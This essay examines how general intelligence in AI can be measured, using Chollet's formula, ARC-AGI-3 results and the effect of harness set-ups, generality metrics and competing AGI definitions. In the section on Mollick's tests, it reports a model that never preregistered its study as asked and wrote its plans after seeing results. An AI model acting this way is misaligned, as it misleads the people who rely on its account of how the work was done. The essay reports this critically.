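Suppose a system trains on the weeks of 2021 to 2025, and the shortest program for the full ISO rule is 100 symbols long. The simplest program that fits the training weeks gives every year 52 weeks. Turning that program into the full rule takes another 30 symbols, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.3. Suppose also that two systems with priors of 0.2 both learn the full rule. One learns from its examples immediately, for an experience of 0.5, and scores 0.3/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.43. The other has to see the same examples repeatedly, for an experience of 1.3, and scores 0.3/(0.2 + 1.3), or 0.2. The first is about twice as intelligent on this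 task, even though both end up with the same skill.

If a system trains on all 20,871 weeks, the simplest program that fits its examples is already the full rule. The generalisation difficulty is therefore zero, and the system gets no credit however well it performs, just like an ordinary calendar program.

The formula also includes a skill threshold, which determines how much failure to tolerate. Chollet describes this threshold as subjective, and he counts only training that brings a system's skill up to it. A system that fails only in week 53 has solved the task if the threshold is 99 per cent, but gets no credit if it is 100 per cent.

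Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program for a task. Chollet offers the definition as a guide for designing tests and doesn't claim it is the only correct one.

Chollet also regards general intelligence as a matter of degree, and people as much more specialised than they think. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They can hardly handle four-dimensional shapes at all. Chollet can accept these failures because he measures human-like intelligence only over tasks that matter to people. Working out week numbers is one of those tasks, so he would ask how many examples the system that fails in week 53 needs to get it right.

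### Games without instructions

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test this kind of learning. Solving them requires only knowledge that people have from a very early age, such as the fact that objects persist, and each puzzle is supposed to be new to whoever attempts it. Models have nearly mastered the first two versions, which use coloured grids. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the first and 90.4 per cent on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

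The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does and what the goal is. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. On each level, a system that succeeds gets

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the system needs 100, it scores only 1 per cent. This penalises systems that find the answer by trying everything.

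People solved all 135 games, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100 per cent. At launch, the scoring formula used the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players as its human baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. Someone who always took 1.44 times as many actions as the baseline player would get about that score.

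Models improved quickly. At the launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37 per cent, and a revised calculation in April put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50 per cent. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 30.2 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in one that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory.

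### Notes and memory

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two set-ups. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The other keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it becomes too long.

The set-up made more difference than how much the model reasoned. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in OpenAI's set-up, 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning in the standard set-up.

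OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The set-up also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut its output to a sixth.

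A person who forgot their thoughts after every move and had to rely on brief notes would probably do badly at these games too. Much of the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent therefore seems to come from poor memory rather than an inability to work out the rules. As with the babies who dropped their toys, the first test partly hid an ability that became clear once an obstacle was removed.

Extra software can also make a model look more capable than it is. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game, using software in which people had supplied a strategy for that game. The strategy didn't work on an unfamiliar game, where the model scored zero.

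Chollet makes a similar distinction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He objects to software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided testers report them and their cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, though it still thinks a future general intelligence should be able to succeed with only its own notes.

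The choice of set-up also affects comparisons over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the scores come from different set-ups. In the standard set-up, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in less than two months, which is still remarkable.

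### What the games leave out

With OpenAI's memory settings, Astra also learned the games efficiently. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. In Chollet's formula, these actions are part of a system's experience.

But the formula also counts the knowledge and training a system brings to the test, which the game scores leave out. A language model may have read descriptions of thousands of games, and its developers may have trained it on similar ones. In 2019, Chollet wrote that people shouldn't use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. By that standard, Astra's results show that it can learn a new game from very little play, but they don't show how much training it needed to become so good at learning games.

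Another test gives some reason for caution. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The model's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a puzzle with common mechanics, stating the hidden rules before its first move, but scored lower than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, but his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

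ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### Failing at easy things

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure that, unlike Chollet's formula, records which instances a system gets wrong. Their paper, *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), distinguishes capability, how much a system can do, from generality, how consistently it succeeds up to a given level of difficulty.

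Suppose a test has 100 items, ranked from easiest to hardest, and two systems each solve 50. The first solves the 50 easiest. The second solves half the items at every level of difficulty, so it solves some of the hardest but fails half of the easiest. Both have the same capability, but the first is more general, because anyone who knows its capability can predict which items it will solve.

We can put a number on the difference. Let *p*(*h*) be a system's success rate at difficulty *h*, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its capability *C* is the area under the curve of *p*(*h*), and its scatter *S* is given by

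*S*² = 2∫*h* *p*(*h*) d*h* − *C*².

*C* is 50 for both systems. The integral is 1,250 for the first, so *S*² = 2,500 − 2,500 = 0. It is 2,500 for the second, so *S*² = 5,000 − 2,500 = 2,500 and *S* is 50. A system with lower scatter is more general.

This explains what is so odd about the model that solved nearly every scrambled 15-puzzle but failed on boards that were almost finished. Those failures barely affected its coverage, but the scatter weights every level of difficulty equally, so failing at the easiest levels would count heavily against it.

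How general a system looks depends on how we rank the items by difficulty. If we rank dates by the number of steps needed to place them, a system that fails only in week 53 is failing on dates of ordinary difficulty, so it counts as less general. If we rank them by how often people get them wrong, week 53 may be at the hard end, and the same system would then look almost perfectly general. People would also look very uneven on a scale based on what is easy for computers, since most can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads.

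The difficulty ranking must also be independent of the system's own results, because if we called an item hard whenever the system failed it, every system would count as perfectly general.

### Coffee in any kitchen

Some proposed tests of general intelligence require a system to do an everyday job in an arbitrary place. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested that a robot should be able to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Chollet uses this as an example of broad generalisation, because the robot's designers can't foresee every kitchen. In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a harder version, in which an AI system has to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

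It is hard to show that a robot can make coffee in *any* kitchen. A laboratory demonstration covers one kitchen, and nobody can list all the others. If a robot made coffee in 300 randomly chosen kitchens without a failure, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 1 per cent, but only for the kinds of kitchen in the sample. A fair test would also have to allow some failures, because people sometimes can't find the filters or work the machine.

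Language models are getting better at controlling robots. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 per cent. This is rapid progress, but success in simulation doesn't show that a model could control a real robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

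Marcus also has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. The bet, which is still open, covers ten tasks they agreed on in December 2024. If AI can do at least eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

Several of the ten tasks involve arbitrary instances, such as following a film the system hasn't seen or learning almost any new video game within hours, though cooking isn't among them. Astra's results are relevant to the video game task, although the ARC games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Other tasks, such as making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, are beyond nearly everyone, so the bet is partly about how advanced AI's abilities are, as well as how broad. Brundage can also win if the system fails two tasks completely,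 so one that couldn't place dates in week 53 might still win him the bet.

### Has AI already got there?

In early 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence (*Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*). Part of their evidence was that models had passed the Turing test.

The best argument for this position is the human-parity reply. People count as generally intelligent because they can do many kinds of things reasonably well, despite their failures. On this view, a system that can write programs, explain the law and correctly place 99.66 per cent of dates is generally intelligent too, and its trouble with week 53 is an ordinary gap in its knowledge.

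Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus disagree. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) originally meant flexible, robust competence in a wide range of environments. Good benchmark results don't show this, they say, because developers often train models on similar questions, and the models then do worse when conditions change slightly. They would want to know how the calendar system handles unfamiliar questions before giving it any credit for its 99.66 per cent score.

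They also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In their example, a 1960s experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people from photographs without, even when the photographs were new to them. Nobody concludes from this that pigeons can reason flexibly. But other tests of behaviour would soon show what the pigeons can't do, so the example is a better argument for varied tests than against judging by behaviour.

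A study of news sources supports their case more directly. Language models often gave the same final reliability ratings as people, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings. If a model is also fully confident in its wrong answers about week 53, its users have no reason to check them.

Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns from it. Firms can be slow to use a capable system for reasons such as cost, regulation or habit, so low returns don't show that the system lacks intelligence.

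Some of their other claims have also become dated. They wrote that models were unreliable when faced with novelty, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was below 1 per cent or the test had not yet come out. Astra's later results seriously challenge that claim, though the Witness results suggest it still holds for some models and games.

The older definition doesn't settle the dispute either. Marcus and his colleagues cite a well-known version by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That ability comes in degrees, and the definition sets no minimum range of environments or maximum rate of failure.

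### A profile of ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make the standard more precise. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They break this standard into ten abilities, based on a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

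| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a profile that Hendrycks and his co-authors, who include Marcus, call "jagged". The total hides such gaps, just as mean accuracy can hide a range of dates on which a system always fails. A model could score 90 and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next, which would be a severe disability in a person.

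Requiring all 100 points, by contrast, may be too strict if the standard is meant to be one well-educated adult. The questions include one about the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, which many such adults couldn't answer.

Failing in week 53 would hardly affect this score, since few adults know the rule for week numbers. Forgetting the rule after someone had explained it would matter more. One of the memory tests measures whether a system can learn a sequence of steps and carry it out later when given only its name. A model that learned the Thursday rule one day and had forgotten it by the next would fail, however well it had applied the rule at first.

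### Jagged AGI

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, uses a more lenient definition in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. For him, AGI is an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. In November 2026 he judged that Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" met this definition, and called it "Jagged AGI".

Mollick gave the model difficult jobs in several fields. It turned a tiny keyboard with a few lights, a knob and a joystick into a console with six games, although he could find no public instructions for doing so. It also chose a research question about the cost of registering a company, found the data and wrote a paper estimating that registrations rose by about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students.

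The paper was also 182 pages long, because the model added a new analysis for every criticism and never cut anything. When Mollick asked for a website about a famously hard literature course, the first version was accurate but dull. The model could fix such problems within minutes once he pointed them out, but it didn't identify them on its own.

Mollick says the model's unevenness is no longer a matter of simple errors, but his own examples partly contradict this. Simple errors have become rarer but still occur. He had asked the model to preregister its study, which means publishing the plan before seeing the results. It never did, and it wrote some of its plans after it had earlier results. The same model got every answer right in only 73.7 per cent of the families in Humanity's First Exam, where all the questions are easy.

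Because Mollick's definition refers only to *most* experts and *most* tasks, a system can meet it and still fail completely at some tasks. A system that always fails in week 53 could easily meet it, particularly as a human expert would just look at a calendar. The definition is useful for deciding whether to give a system a job, but much less useful for predicting whether the system will detect cases it can't handle.

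### A missing ability

A less generous explanation of jaggedness is that current models lack people's ability to work in an unfamiliar situation without losing track of what is going on. People can do this partly because they notice when their usual ideas don't fit. If models lack this *strong generalisation*, they need enormous amounts of training data to cover the situations they can't otherwise handle.

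This would explain why experts often get more out of a model than beginners, since they notice its mistakes and correct them. It would also explain why models can seem close to general intelligence for years. Each failure looks like a small mistake that developers can correct, but correcting it doesn't supply the missing ability.

On this view, the most telling fact about the system that fails in week 53 is that it puts two different Mondays in the same week without noticing anything wrong. A person who had written down both answers would probably see that this is impossible, even without knowing the rule. A tester could show the system both answers and ask whether they are consistent. If it found the contradiction and worked out where the extra week belonged, that would count against this explanation.

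This explanation is hard to disprove because its defenders can attribute almost any success to training data. They therefore need to say beforehand what a model would have to do to prove them wrong. Learning unfamiliar games was a reasonable candidate, and Astra did it. Defenders can reply that developers knew what kind of game to expect, so private tests with unusual rules, like some of the games in Witness, are more informative.

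### Red cars and blue cars

The last position is that general intelligence is all or nothing. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that nobody could build a general intelligence that drives red cars but not blue ones, because these are the same ability. The essay applies the same reasoning to more worrying pairs of abilities, such as designing new technology and deceiving people.

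The essay's main analogy is with computers. A machine that meets a fairly simple condition, called Turing-completeness, can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, but a machine that falls just short can't carry out all of them. The essay suggests that general intelligence might have a similar threshold, and that people are above it because they can learn to think about anything from chess strategy to quantum mechanics, with pen and paper if necessary.

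The analogy shows that some abilities have sharp thresholds, but not that intelligence does. An ordinary laptop is Turing-complete within the limits of its memory, but it isn't intelligent without the right program. Chollet would also reject the claim about people, because he thinks that human thinking suits only a small part of possible tasks and that pen and paper extend it only gradually.

Ordinary networks can have gaps like being able to drive red cars but not blue ones. Lake and Baroni's early network could follow the command "walk twice" but usually failed at "jump twice", although it could follow "jump" on its own. This doesn't refute the essay's claim, which is about general intelligences, but it shows that abilities that seem identical to us can be separate in a machine.

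The essay doesn't treat one failure in week 53 as proof that a system isn't generally intelligent, because a system could have a weak general ability that it seldom uses, while habits and specialised methods determine most of its answers. Such a system might misplace week 53 out of habit. The essay compares this to people, who aren't generally intelligent when they aren't concentrating.

Conversely, a system could handle every instance of a task without being generally intelligent. The essay holds that language models of its time had no general ability at all, only a vast collection of methods for known kinds of problem. If one of those methods was the Thursday rule, the model could place every week in the calendar and still not be generally intelligent. The essay concedes that these two kinds of system are very hard to tell apart from the outside. Researchers would have to look inside the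 model to find general ability while it was still weak, and the essay says they don't yet have the tools to do so.
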